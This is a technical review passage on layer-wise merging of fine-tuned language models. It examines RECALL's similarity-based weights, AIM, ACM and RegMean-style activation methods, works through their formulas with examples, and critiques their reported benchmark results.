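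## RECALL: setting each layer's merge weights by similarity

RECALL offers a way to check whether merges based on similar hidden states work well. If they do, the doubts about what that similarity reveals would matter less. For each layer, RECALL sets every model's merge weight by how closely that model's hidden states match those of the newest model. Wang and colleagues compared it with plain averaging, DARE and sequential training, mostly on Llama-2-7B-chat.

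Wang and colleagues based RECALL on their finding that copies of a model tuned on different tasks have similar hidden states in the early layers and diverge in the deep ones. Copies tuned on film-review sentiment and on reading comprehension stayed more similar to each other in the middle and upper layers than copies tuned on medical questions and on translation. They infer that averaging every layer in the same proportions is risky, especially in the upper layers, where the copies have specialised most.

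Deep layers can look different without having changed much themselves. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a difference that arises in layer 3 can still be there in layer 30. RECALL uses this accumulated difference. A related method, *ES-Merging* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026), addresses the problem by measuring how much the difference grows from one layer to the next.

### From a new task to a merged model

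RECALL starts with a base model, one or more existing experts and the training data for a new task.

1. Fine-tune the base model on the new data to get the newest model.
2. Run all of the new data through the newest model. At each layer, average the hidden states of a text's tokens, which gives one vector per text.
3. At each layer, sort these vectors into 20 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of 20 centres. Keep the text closest to each centre, and pool the texts chosen at all layers.
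4. Run the pooled texts through every model and average over tokens again.
5. At each layer, compute the RBF similarity between the newest model's vector and each model's vector for the same text, with a width of 1. Averaging over the texts gives one similarity S_q for each model q.
6. Turn the similarities into weights that add up to one, using the softmax function:

w_q = exp(S_q) / [exp(S₁) + … + exp(S_n)].

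7. Multiply each model's weights in that layer by its w_q and add them up.

Llama-2-7B has 33 sets of hidden states, counting the initial token vectors and the outputs of its 32 layers. RECALL therefore selects at most 33 × 20 = 660 texts and computes 33 groups of merge weights.

Suppose that, for one text at one layer, the newest model has the hidden state (1.0, 2.0), expert A has (1.2, 2.1) and expert B has (2.5, 0.5). The squared distances from the newest model are 0.05 for A and 4.5 for B, which give similarities of 0.98 and 0.11. The newest model's similarity to itself is 1. The softmax converts these similarities into merge weights of 42 per cent for the newest model, 41 per cent for A and 17 per cent for B. If a parameter in that layer is 0.30 in the newest model, 0.10 in A and 0.80 in B, its merged value is 0.30, compared with 0.40 under plain averaging.

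RECALL needs no data from earlier tasks, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by data-free, but step 2 runs all of the new task's training data through the newest model. Someone combining experts downloaded from the internet usually has no such data for any of them. Storing the vectors from step 2, one per example and layer, takes about 35 gigabytes at two bytes per number for SQuAD2.0, a reading test with 130,000 training examples in their set-up. Step 3 also clusters every text at every layer. Only the later steps take little compute, because they use just the selected texts.

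RECALL also never checks the merged model's hidden states, although its name refers to aligned representations. It uses the similarities only to set each model's share of the merge at each layer. Cai and colleagues contrast weighting methods of this kind with methods that solve for merged weights whose outputs match those of the original models. Those methods use the hidden states more directly.

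### How far the weights can move

RBF similarity lies between 0 and 1, so exp(S) lies between 1 and 2.72, and no model can get more than 2.72 times the weight of another. The newest model always has a similarity of 1, so no other model can outweigh it.

With two models, the newest model's share is e/(e + exp(S)), where S is the older model's similarity to it. This share is 50 per cent when their hidden states are identical (S = 1) and 73 per cent when they are completely dissimilar (S = 0). With n models, the newest model's share is between 1/n and e/(e + n − 1), and the smallest possible share for any other model is 1/(1 + (n − 1)e).

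| Models in the merge | Newest model | Each other model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 to 73 | 27 to 50 |
| 5 | 20 to 40 | 8 to 32 |
| 20 | 5 to 13 | 2 to 12 |

*Possible share of a layer under RECALL, in per cent.*

RECALL can therefore change a model's weight but cannot reduce it to zero. In a five-way merge, an expert whose update damages every other task still contributes at least 8 per cent of each layer. Dividing each similarity by a constant, or temperature, before the softmax would widen the range of possible weights, and Lee and colleagues include a temperature in their method. With a temperature of 0.25, the newer of two models could get up to 98 per cent of the weight.

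RECALL gives the older model less weight in layers where the two models differ more, which is hard to reconcile with preventing forgetting. Where they process text in the same way, it splits the weights equally, though the choice probably matters least there. Where they differ most, it gives the older model as little as 27 per cent of the weight. The older model's specialised abilities probably depend on those layers, so RECALL favours the new task where the risk of forgetting is greatest.

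The width of 1 may also make the weights much cruder than the formula suggests. At that width, even modest differences between hidden states reduce the similarity almost to zero, which may happen to every older model in the deep layers. A five-way merge would then give the newest model 40 per cent of such a layer and each older model 15 per cent, however much the older models differed from one another. If so, a fixed rule that increased the newest model's share with depth would produce nearly the same merge without using hidden states. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues publish neither the merge weights nor results for other widths.

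### One expert and its base

The first experiments used five tasks. SST-2 has film reviews to classify as positive or negative, SQuAD2.0 has answerable and unanswerable questions about passages, and RACE has reading questions from English exams in Chinese schools. MedMCQA has multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and IWSLT2017 has talks to translate from English into French. Wang and colleagues trained one LoRA expert per task, merged each with the base model, and tested each merged model on all five.

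| Expert tuned on | Unmerged | Averaging | DARE | LM-Cocktail | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 43.6 | 35.9 | 40.2 | 40.0 | 43.9 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 55.0 | 50.8 | 54.5 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
| Translation | 40.3 | 40.9 | 44.4 | 40.7 | 45.3 |
| RACE | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.5 | 44.9 | 42.9 |
| MedMCQA | 22.4 | 17.6 | 30.1 | 22.7 | 38.3 |
| Mean | 40.8 | 36.8 | 42.3 | 39.9 | 45.0 |

*Average score on the five tests after merging with the base model, from Wang and colleagues. DARE here precedes plain averaging. LM-Cocktail sets the shares by comparing losses on validation examples.*

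RECALL has the best mean score, but it leads for only three of the five experts. Its lead is largest for the medical expert, mostly because of one test, SST-2. The base model scored 88.0 on SST-2 and the medical expert scored 9.9. Merging the two models by simple averaging produced a model that scored 0.1, while merging them with RECALL produced one that scored 70.3.

A score of 0.1 on a two-way question almost certainly means the model failed to answer in the expected form. The four scores also don't change steadily from base to expert. RECALL uses between 50 and 73 per cent of the expert in every layer, so it lies between the plain average and the expert, yet it scored far above both. Small changes in the merge seem to determine whether the model answers in the right format. Without the SST-2 column, RECALL's lead over DARE in the overall mean shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.9.

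The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of varying the expert's weight by layer from the effect of giving the expert more weight overall. With only one expert and the base, each merged layer is θ₀ + wτ, where τ is the task vector and w lies between 0.50 and 0.73. Plain averaging fixes w at 0.50, so RECALL always gives the expert at least as much weight. That could explain why RECALL scored higher than averaging on the expert's own task in four of the five cases. A merge with w fixed at, say, 0.65 in every layer would show whether varying w by layer helps, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

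### Five experts in one model

Merging the five experts without the base gives a fairer comparison. RECALL and plain averaging both use weights that sum to one, so RECALL can only redistribute weight among the experts.

| Test | Base | Own expert | Averaging | DARE | RECALL | RECALL's merging loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 88.0 | 95.8 | 91.3 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 6.9 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 0.9 | 85.5 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 77.7 | 9.1 |
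| Translation | 9.6 | 45.3 | 35.9 | 36.9 | 33.1 | 26.9 |
| RACE | 50.1 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 13.2 |
| MedMCQA | 35.9 | 45.5 | 37.2 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 12.5 |
| Average | 36.9 | 71.6 | 59.8 | 60.9 | 62.8 | 13.7 |

*Scores on Llama-2-7B-chat, from Wang and colleagues, with merging losses in per cent calculated from them. They list exact match as the translation metric, but the scores look more like a measure of overlap with a reference translation.*

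RECALL beats plain averaging by 3.0 points and DARE by 1.9. Its average merging loss is 13.7 per cent, compared with 17.3 for averaging and 15.0 for DARE. These results are respectable for such different tasks, but the merged model still scores almost nine points below the experts on their own tests.

RECALL beats averaging by 9.8 points on SQuAD2.0 and 7.5 on RACE, both reading comprehension tests, and by 2.7 on the medical questions. It does worse than averaging on SST-2 and on translation, which also has the largest merging loss. One would expect this pattern if the similarities had shifted weight towards experts that process text in a similar way and away from the translation expert, whose skill no other expert shares.

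This explanation is hard to check because Wang and colleagues don't say which of the five experts counted as the newest, or which task supplied the sample texts. Both choices affect every merge weight. If the SQuAD2.0 expert was the newest, its high score would partly reflect the larger share that RECALL always gives the newest model. Repeating the merge with each expert in turn as the newest would show whether this happened. Each merge also has only one reported score, with no repeated runs.

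In the same experiment, adding the base model to the merge as a sixth member showed how much the overall scale of the updates matters. Average scores fell to 52.6 for plain averaging, 56.6 for DARE and 56.9 for RECALL, and LM-Cocktail scored 50.5. The base's task vector is zero, so including it in a plain average only reduces the scale λ on each expert's update from 1/5 to 1/6. That small reduction lowered the average by 7.2 points, more than twice RECALL's gain over plain averaging in the five-model merge. RECALL, which had no way to exclude the base, lost 5.9 points. On the medical questions it scored 34.7, slightly below the untuned model.

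The second result is task arithmetic's average score of only 21.6. Plain averaging of five experts is task arithmetic with λ = 1/5, and it scored 59.8. The low score must therefore come from a badly chosen λ, which Wang and colleagues don't report. A λ somewhat above 1/5 might have beaten plain averaging, since scores were still rising steeply between 1/6 and 1/5. Task arithmetic with a tuned λ would have been the obvious comparison for RECALL, which sets 33 groups of weights, though tuning λ would have required validation examples.

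Wang and colleagues also merged five experts based on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, this time including the base.

| Test | Base | Own expert | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 37.0 | 98.5 | 81.5 |
| Translation | 41.9 | 52.6 | 45.0 |
| RACE | 87.7 | 99.2 | 91.9 |
| MedMCQA | 52.5 | 97.7 | 59.1 |
| Average | 62.4 | 89.0 | 74.3 |

*Scores on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, from Wang and colleagues.*

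The merged model beat the base on every test, and its average across all five was higher than that of any single expert, the best of which averaged 62.7. This shows that these experts can be combined, but Wang and colleagues tested no other merging method on Qwen, so plain averaging might have worked equally well.

The medical scores look odd because tuning raised Llama from 35.9 to 45.5 on these questions but raised Qwen from 52.5 to 97.7. This could be because Qwen's training data included test questions. If so, the expert had memorised answers, and the merged model's 59.1 is weak evidence of how well merging preserves medical knowledge.

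### The choice of similarity measure

Wang and colleagues repeated the five-expert merge with other measures in place of the RBF kernel, including Euclidean distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the overall distance between two sets of vectors.

| Rule for the merge weights | SST-2 | SQuAD2.0 | Translation | RACE | MedMCQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 89.1 | 77.7 | 33.1 | 74.4 | 39.9 | 62.8 |
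| None (plain averaging) | 91.3 | 67.9 | 35.9 | 66.9 | 37.2 | 59.8 |
| CKA | 83.9 | 68.0 | 33.3 | 65.2 | 36.9 | 57.5 |
| Cosine | 83.8 | 68.0 | 33.2 | 65.2 | 37.0 | 57.5 |
| Euclidean | 88.7 | 26.7 | 43.6 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 46.5 |
| MMD | 65.8 | 28.9 | 41.3 | 50.9 | 36.6 | 44.7 |

*Scores for five merged Llama-2-7B-chat experts, from Wang and colleagues.*

Wang and colleagues' comparison of similarity measures leaves out plain averaging, which uses no similarity at all and did better than both cosine and CKA. Basing merge weights on the similarity of hidden states therefore helped with only one of the three measures that actually track similarity. They also appear to have picked that measure using the same five tests on which they report RECALL's results, which tends to make the chosen measure look better than it is.

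Cosine and CKA scored almost the same on every test, probably because both stay high for copies of one base model. If the newest of five models has a similarity of 1 and the other four have 0.8, the softmax gives 23 per cent to the newest and 19 per cent to each of the others. These weights are very close to plain averaging, yet the SST-2 score fell by more than seven points. Either some similarities were much lower than 0.8 or the SST-2 score is extremely sensitive to the merge weights. If it is that sensitive, RBF's three-point lead is weak evidence that its weights were better.

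The Euclidean and MMD results have a different problem, because both formulas, as printed, measure distance rather than similarity. The Euclidean formula divides the distance between two hidden states by the largest such distance, so it gives 0 for identical states and 1 for the most different pair. The MMD formula also gives 0 for identical sets and rises as they move apart. Feeding either into the softmax gives more weight to less similar models, so the newest model, at distance zero from itself, gets the smallest weight.

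If the code matches the printed formulas, these two rows show the results of reversing RECALL's rule. The translation scores fit this reading. They rose to 43.6 and 41.3, close to the translation expert's own 45.3, as expected if that expert's hidden states differed most from the newest model's. But the SQuAD2.0 scores fell about 40 points below plain averaging, so the reversed rule did much worse overall, which would support RECALL's direction on these tasks. If the printed formulas are wrong and the code used a corrected version, the two rows only show that two measures performed badly.

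### Five tasks in sequence

The experiment closest to continual learning trained on the five tasks in a fixed order and merged after each one. It compared RECALL with plain LoRA tuning and with EWC, which penalises changes to important weights.

| Test, in training order | Plain LoRA tuning | EWC | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.8 → 14.8 | 95.8 → 67.4 | 94.5 → 80.6 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 87.4 → 68.1 | 88.3 → 64.8 | 86.3 → 62.4 |
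| MedMCQA | 42.6 → 39.8 | 42.5 → 39.7 | 40.7 → 36.2 |
| Translation | 45.3 → 34.9 | 47.9 → 33.5 | 45.7 → 43.1 |
| RACE | 86.2 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| Final average | 48.7 | 58.6 | 62.3 |
| Final average without SST-2 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 57.7 |

*Score just after learning each task → score at the end of the sequence, from Wang and colleagues. The last row is calculated from their figures.*

RECALL's final average is 13.5 points above plain tuning and 3.7 above EWC. Nearly all of the gap with plain tuning comes from SST-2, and without that task the two averages are half a point apart. SST-2 is also the only task whose scores Wang and colleagues plot over time, and they conclude from those curves that RECALL resists forgetting better than plain tuning and EWC.

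On the other three tasks, RECALL forgot about as much as plain tuning overall, but the losses fell on different tasks. Average forgetting was 10.3 points for RECALL, 10.9 for plain tuning and 13.6 for EWC. RECALL lost 24.0 points on SQuAD2.0, more than plain tuning, and finished with the lowest score of the three methods. On the medical questions it ended at 36.2, almost the same as the untuned base model's 35.9, so the merges had erased nearly all the gain from medical training. RECALL did much better on translation, where it lost 2.6 points while plain tuning lost 10.4.

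Plain tuning's final score on SST-2 is 14.8, far below the 50 or so that guessing would give. The score was still 76.4 after the fourth task and collapsed when the model trained on RACE. RACE requires an answer of A, B, C or D, while SST-2 requires the word "positive" or "negative". The most likely explanation is that the model had started answering sentiment questions in the wrong form, for example with a letter, but this is an inference because Wang and colleagues don't show the answers.

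The paper's other experiments support this explanation. Four experts trained only on multiple-choice questions, two based on Llama and two on Qwen, scored between 0.6 and 28.9 on SST-2, whereas a model that had merely lost its ability to judge sentiment would score near 50. The four experts trained on translation or answering questions from passages scored between 82.7 and 92.6. But training on lettered answers doesn't always cause the failure. Earlier in the same sequence, the model had trained on the medical questions, which also have lettered answers, and it still scored 88.3 on SST-2 afterwards.

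If the explanation is right, RECALL's clearest success is keeping the model able to answer in the format each question requires. That is useful, but it is different from preserving knowledge, and there may be easier ways to achieve it. Rescoring the answers with a more tolerant rule, or adding a few examples of the expected format to the prompt, would show how much knowledge plain tuning had lost. RECALL's score of 80.6 on SST-2 is also below the 88.0 that the base model scored before any training.

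The description of the experiment is not entirely clear about whether each new model started from the base or from the latest merged model. The scores suggest the latter, which is chained training. If every expert had started from the base, four rounds of merging would have left at most 9 per cent of the SQuAD2.0 update in any layer, because each later merge at least halves what is already there. So little of the update is unlikely to raise the SQuAD2.0 score from the base's 0.9 to 62.4. The merged model also scored higher on RACE (89.0) than the expert trained on RACE alone (85.7).

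With chained training, each merge scales down only the newest change, to between 50 and 73 per cent in each layer. Any merge with a share in that range would have a similar protective effect, so without a comparison with plain averaging after each task, it is impossible to tell whether the similarities contributed anything. The experiment also used only one task order, and results of chained training can vary considerably with order.

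### Stated limits and later work

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that RECALL needs several models tuned on related tasks, all with the same architecture and matching tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens). They note that the choice of sample texts can influence the merge, and they leave open how the method would perform with dozens of tasks or alongside penalties during training. The formula suggests that similarity can do little to prevent dilution when many models are merged at once. In a single merge of twenty models, the newest gets at most 13 per cent of a layer.

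Song and Zheng describe recent methods that set each layer's merge weights from the size or structure of the models' parameters instead of from hidden states, so they need no data. These methods share RECALL's premise that layers contribute unequally to specialised behaviour, but Wang and colleagues did not compare RECALL with any of them.

Lee and colleagues weight models by nearly the opposite principle to RECALL's. They merged three descendants of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that handle molecules, proteins and cells. To choose the weights, they fed the models examples of all three kinds of input, so the method needs data from every specialism. Each model gets more weight in the layers where its hidden states are further from the base model's, on the reasoning that a large difference marks where a model has specialised.

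RECALL agrees with Lee and colleagues' rule when there is only one expert. If the expert has moved far from the base in a layer, their similarity there is low, and RECALL gives the expert more weight in that layer. But when there are several experts, RECALL gives a small weight to an expert that processes text differently from all the others, while Lee and colleagues' rule gives it a large one.

On tests of whether a molecule interacts with a protein, Lee and colleagues' merge scored 65.7 per cent, compared with 64.5 for plain averaging. On tests of a drug's effect on cells, it scored 87.4, compared with 78.9. We can't tell how much of these gains came from the layer rule, because the method also uses gradients to set separate weights for individual entries within each layer. Still, the gains are hard to reconcile with a general rule that more similar models should get more weight. The better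 rule probably depends on whether interference or the loss of a rare skill is more likely in the merge.

Independent tests of RECALL are scarce. Cai and colleagues list it among the methods that reduce forgetting, but they add no new results. Lee and colleagues compared their method with nine other merging methods, but not with RECALL. The evidence for RECALL's reported advantage over plain averaging still comes from one team's experiments, nearly all on a single model from 2023.

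## Using activations to protect what a model already relies on

RECALL uses hidden states to set how much each model contributes to each merged layer. Hidden states can also help identify the weights that an existing ability depends on, so that a merge changes those weights less. EWC also limits changes to important weights, but it does so during training and uses gradients to identify them.

*Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models* (Nobari, ArjomandBigdeli et al., 2025) introduced AIM, which protects the weights that receive a base model's largest inputs. *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) introduced ACM, which sets a coefficient for each layer by comparing the base model with each expert. An earlier paper, *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (Jin, Ren et al., 2022), used activations in RegMean,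 which looks for merged weights that reproduce each expert's outputs layer by layer. It compared RegMean with Fisher merging, which averages each weight across the experts according to the squared gradients that EWC also uses.

| Method | Signal comes from | Text used | Finest unit it can protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Base model's activations | General text | Input channel |
| ACM | Base and expert activations | Reasoning problems | Layer |
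| RegMean | Each expert's activations | That expert's own task | Input channel or combination of channels |
| Fisher merging | Each expert's gradients | That expert's own task | Single weight |

### Why large inputs matter

Suppose a layer takes an input vector x and computes xW, so that each row of W belongs to one coordinate of x, or input channel. (Earlier formulas wrote the same operation as Wx, with the channels in columns.) If a merge changes W by D, the output changes by

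xD = x₁D₁ + x₂D₂ + …,

where xᵢ is the value in channel i and Dᵢ is row i of D. Each row's contribution is proportional to its input. Adding 0.1 to a weight changes the output by 1 if the channel carries 10, but by only 0.1 if it carries 1.

AIM therefore shrinks the merged update most where inputs are large.

1. Run a sample of general text through the base model and record the average absolute value of each input channel. Nobari and colleagues used text from the Pile, a large public collection that resembles pre-training data.
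2. Divide each average by the largest one in its layer, which gives every channel an activity A between 0 and 1.
3. Merge the experts with any method, then scale the resulting change Δ to each weight according to its channel:

θ_merged = θ₀ + [1 − A(1 − ω)]Δ.

The constant ω sets the strength of the protection, and ω = 1 turns it off. At ω = 0.4, the value in the main experiments, the factor is 1 − 0.6A. A change of 0.010 would shrink to 0.004 in the most active channel and to 0.0094 in a channel with a tenth of that activity.

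Dividing by the largest channel's activity makes the method sensitive to outliers, and language models often have a few channels that are far more active than the rest. If the most active channel is 100 times as active as a typical one, the typical channel's factor is 0.994, so AIM leaves most of the layer's update almost unchanged.

Input size is also an incomplete measure of importance, because the contributions of different channels can cancel. If the input is (10, 1) and the weights change by (0.1, −1), the output changes by 1 − 1 = 0. AIM would shrink the first change much more than the second, which would introduce an error.

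AIM needs no data from earlier tasks, but because it uses general text, it gives little protection to a skill added by an earlier merge unless that skill relies on the same channels as ordinary text. In sequential merging, a developer could treat the current merged model as the base and record its activations before each merge. Nobari and colleagues tested only single merges and left the use of the experts' activations to future work.

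### What "up to 40%" means

Nobari and colleagues tested AIM on three expert models based on Llama-2-13B, one each for instruction-following, mathematics and code. They merged each pair and all three together with five methods, giving 20 merges to compare with and without AIM. They scored the models on six benchmarks covering code, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following.

The abstract reports an increase in benchmark performance of up to 40 per cent. This figure refers to hypervolume gain, not accuracy. Hypervolume gain measures how much a merged model adds to the combinations of scores that the existing models already offer.

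With two benchmarks, each model's scores define a rectangle with one corner at zero. If the experts score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), a merged model at (0.5, 0.5) adds a square with sides of 0.3 that neither expert's rectangle covers. The merged model's gain is the square root of that area, 0.3. Raising both of its scores by 20 per cent, to 0.6, increases the gain by 33 per cent, to 0.4. With six benchmarks, the gain is the sixth root of the added six-dimensional volume.

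AIM raised the hypervolume gain in 16 of the 20 merges. Nobari and colleagues report increases above 40 per cent in four of the 20. One of those four appears to be a merge whose gain rose from 0.00 to 0.05, so a percentage increase is meaningless there.

| Method, all three experts | Mean of six tests | HumanEval (code) | GSM8K (mathematics) | Hypervolume gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARE, task arithmetic | 29.0 → 33.7 | 11.6 → 15.9 | 49.7 → 60.7 | 0.16 → 0.23 |
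| DARE, TIES | 30.3 → 34.3 | 13.4 → 19.5 | 51.5 → 57.0 | 0.17 → 0.24 |
| Task arithmetic | 29.5 → 33.2 | 11.6 → 15.2 | 52.7 → 58.1 | 0.16 → 0.22 |
| TIES | 27.8 → 26.6 | 21.3 → 20.7 | 29.2 → 23.7 | 0.11 → 0.11 |
| WIDEN | 37.0 → 37.6 | 25.0 → 26.8 | 64.2 → 64.0 | 0.29 → 0.30 |

*Results without → with AIM, from Nobari and colleagues; the means are calculated from their scores. WIDEN separates the weights into components and judges the importance of each.*

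AIM clearly helped three of these methods, by about four points on average. It lowered the TIES merge's scores on four of the six tests, including by 5.5 points on GSM8K, although the unrounded hypervolume gain still rose by 4 per cent. WIDEN without AIM beat every other method with AIM, so choosing a better merging method mattered more than adding AIM.

AIM's largest relative improvements came from merges that had failed badly. When task arithmetic combined the instruction and mathematics experts, AIM raised the HumanEval score from 4.3 to 8.5. The untuned base model scores 17.1, so AIM recovered only about a third of what the merge had lost.

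These improvements may come from shrinking the updates rather than from using activations to decide how much to shrink each one. AIM never enlarges an update, so it always moves the merged model towards the base, and the merges it helped most may have used too large a scale. Nobari and colleagues did not compare AIM with shrinking every weight's update by the same amount. That comparison is especially important because, when they tested different ω values, several methods kept improving, or at least stayed ahead of the unmodified merge, as the shrinkage increased.

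### ACM

ACM compares the base model's activations with each expert's, using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If I is the mutual information in a layer, ACM multiplies the expert's update there by

λ = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−tI)).

When t is positive, a layer with higher mutual information gets a smaller coefficient. Yao and colleagues reason that high mutual information means the expert still processes text much as the base does, so its update is largely redundant. Low mutual information suggests the expert has specialised in that layer and needs its update.

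The method subtracts the maximum mutual information from each layer's value before applying the formula. With t = 0.7, the layer at the maximum has I = 0 and λ = 0.5, while a layer whose mutual information is 1.5 lower has λ = 0.74. In the paper's experiments, the first and last layers had the highest mutual information and kept the least of the expert's update.

ACM thus protects the expert's new skill more than the base model's old ones. It preserves the update most where the expert has moved furthest from the base, which may also be where the update does the most damage. AIM instead protects the base model and does not account for what the expert learned.

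The main experiments merged Qwen2.5-Math models, which answer briefly, with versions trained on the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The goal was to shorten the answers while keeping the accuracy of long reasoning. Yao and colleagues calibrated ACM on about 100 examples from s1K, a set of reasoning questions with both short and long answers. ACM therefore needs no data from old tasks, but the calibration text came from the same domain as the tests.

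| Model | 7B: accuracy | 7B: change in length | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-reasoning model | 54.5 | | 41.0 | |
| TIES | 54.8 | −53.0 | 39.1 | −75.5 |
| AIM | 55.0 | −55.3 | 21.8 | −61.9 |
| ACM with TIES | 55.8 | −55.3 | 43.3 | −73.5 |

*Average accuracy on six mathematics tests and change in answer length, both in per cent, from Yao and colleagues.*

Most of the benefit comes from merging itself, since TIES alone halves the length of the 7B model's answers without lowering accuracy. ACM's lead over AIM on that model depends on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 questions. Without it, AIM averages 60.7 and ACM 60.3.

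AIM's scores on the 1.5B model may contain a mistake, so the gap there may be less decisive than it looks. On three of the six tests, the scores match the unmerged Qwen model's to the decimal, even though the average answer lengths are very different.

Yao and colleagues also merged Llama-2-7B models for mathematics and code, which is closer to combining separate skills. ACM raised the average by 0.1 points over both task arithmetic and TIES, too little to matter. They set t to −1.8 for this experiment, and a negative t reverses the rule, so layers with *more* mutual information keep more of the update. The reasoning behind ACM cannot explain why the opposite rule should suit these models, so the rule's direction seems to need tuning for each merge.

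### RegMean

RegMean addresses the problem of cancelling errors by recording how channels vary together. Let Xᵢ contain the inputs that a layer of expert i receives on its own task, with one row per token. The method chooses the merged matrix W that minimises the total squared difference from the experts' outputs,

Σᵢ ‖XᵢW − XᵢWᵢ‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = (Σᵢ Gᵢ)⁻¹ Σᵢ GᵢWᵢ, with Gᵢ = XᵢᵀXᵢ.

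The diagonal of G contains each channel's total squared activity, and the other entries show which channels are active together. If every expert has the same G, the result is a plain average.

With a single input channel, G is a single number. If two experts have weights of 1 and 3 and their G values are 9 and 1, the merged weight is (9 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10 = 1.2, whereas the mean is 2. The merged weight is closer to the first expert's because that expert's inputs are larger, so an error in its weight would change its output more. When two tasks use entirely separate channels, RegMean can take each channel's row of weights from the expert that uses that channel and reproduce both experts' outputs exactly.

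A developer can store G instead of the old data. For a weight matrix with n inputs, G is an n × n matrix, no matter how many examples went into it. G describes the old task's inputs, so it avoids the weakness of RECALL, which tests old models on text from the new task.

RegMean also suits sequential merging of independent experts. Since the formula contains only sums, a developer can keep the merged weights W_old and a running total G_old for each layer, then add a new expert with

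W = (G_old + G_new)⁻¹(G_oldW_old + G_newW_new).

In the example, the merged weight is 1.2 and the total G is 10. Adding an expert with weight 5 and G = 2 gives (12 + 10)/12 = 1.83, the same result as merging all three at once. Task order therefore makes no difference, and storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

Published models rarely come with these matrices, so someone merging the models usually needs a few examples of each task to compute them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that sharing G could also leak private data. In the extreme case where G is computed from a single token, anyone who has G can recover the layer's input vector up to its sign.

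The exact formula can also be unstable. On T5-base and DeBERTa-large, it produced very poor models until Jin and colleagues multiplied the off-diagonal entries of G by 0.9 or less. This amounts to penalizing the distance between the merged weights and the experts' weights.

| Model and task | Averaging | Fisher merging | RegMean | Separate experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, emotions | 21.3 | 28.3 | 38.7 | 51.0 |
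| T5-base, emotions | 39.5 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 49.4 |
| DeBERTa-large, emotions | 3.0 | 10.9 | 38.3 | 52.5 |
| DeBERTa-large, names in text | 55.4 | 51.0 | 85.5 | 88.3 |

*Scores after merging five emotion classifiers or six models that find names, from Jin and colleagues.*

RegMean worked well in merges where averaging had failed, but on T5-base, where averaging already worked fairly well, it added less than a point. All of these models are small by current standards, and the experts in each merge performed the same task on different kinds of text.

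### Inputs that go out of date

RegMean records each layer's inputs in the separate experts. In the merged model, however, a layer's inputs come from earlier layers that merging has also changed. *Towards Minimizing Feature Drift in Model Merging* (2025) found that the deeper the layer, the more the merged model's hidden states differ from the experts'.

Two methods from August 2025 address this by merging from the first layer upwards and recomputing the inputs along the way. *RegMean++* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025) recomputes them at the start of each transformer block, and *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (Buzzega, Salami and colleagues, 2025) does so before every layer. Eliasof (2026) argues in *CrossMean* that recomputing the inputs is not enough, because the target should also be the original expert's output.

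Suppose an expert's layer has a weight of 4 and receives an input of 1, so it outputs 4. Merging the earlier layers changes the input to 2 for the same text. If no other expert affected this layer, the first two methods would keep the weight at 4, and the output would become 8. A weight of 2 would restore the expert's output. CrossMean lowers the weight part of the way to 2, because it averages over inputs from the merged model, the expert and a model halfway between them. If those inputs are 2, 1 and 1.5, it sets the weight to 3 and the output is 6.

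Eliasof merged four classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, using 256 examples per task. The merged model scored 66.9 with RegMean, 64.0 with recomputed inputs and 72.0 with CrossMean. Recomputing the inputs had helped on image models, so the lower score here suggests that the choice of target matters. Eliasof did not test CrossMean on models that generate text.

Other recent methods try to bring the merged model's hidden states closer to the experts'. *Expert Merging* (2025) learns layer coefficients without labelled data, so that the merged model matches the experts' hidden states and output scores. *FeatCal* (2026) corrects the model after merging, working through the layers in order.

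### Results on larger language models

Buzzega and colleagues report the best result for this family of methods on a larger language model. They merged six LoRA experts based on Llama 3 8B, and their method kept 99.8 per cent of the experts' accuracy, compared with 94.8 for RegMean and 90.3 for task arithmetic. A version without recomputed inputs reached 97.5, so about half of the gain over RegMean came from other changes. The tasks were alike, and most involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each task also kept its own output layer, so the merged model did not have to identify which form of answer a question required.

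Tests on more varied skills are much less favourable. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared eight merging methods on Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. RegMean was competitive on the smaller models but lost its advantage on the larger ones, even with 1,000 of the original training examples per task. Nguyen and colleagues tested their own method on the same expert models.

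| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 37.7 | 45.3 |
| TIES | 38.9 | 48.8 |
| RegMean | 34.0 | 43.5 |
| RegMean++ | 31.9 | 45.7 |

*Average score across instruction-following, mathematics, multilingual, coding and safety tests, from Nguyen and colleagues.*

Both activation-based methods did worse than plain averaging on the 8B model. RegMean scored 33.6 on safety, compared with 56.2 for averaging, although RegMean was better at following instructions. Matching each layer's outputs evidently doesn't guarantee that the whole model behaves well. The squared error in those outputs is higher for a large but harmless deviation than for a small one that changes whether the model refuses a request.

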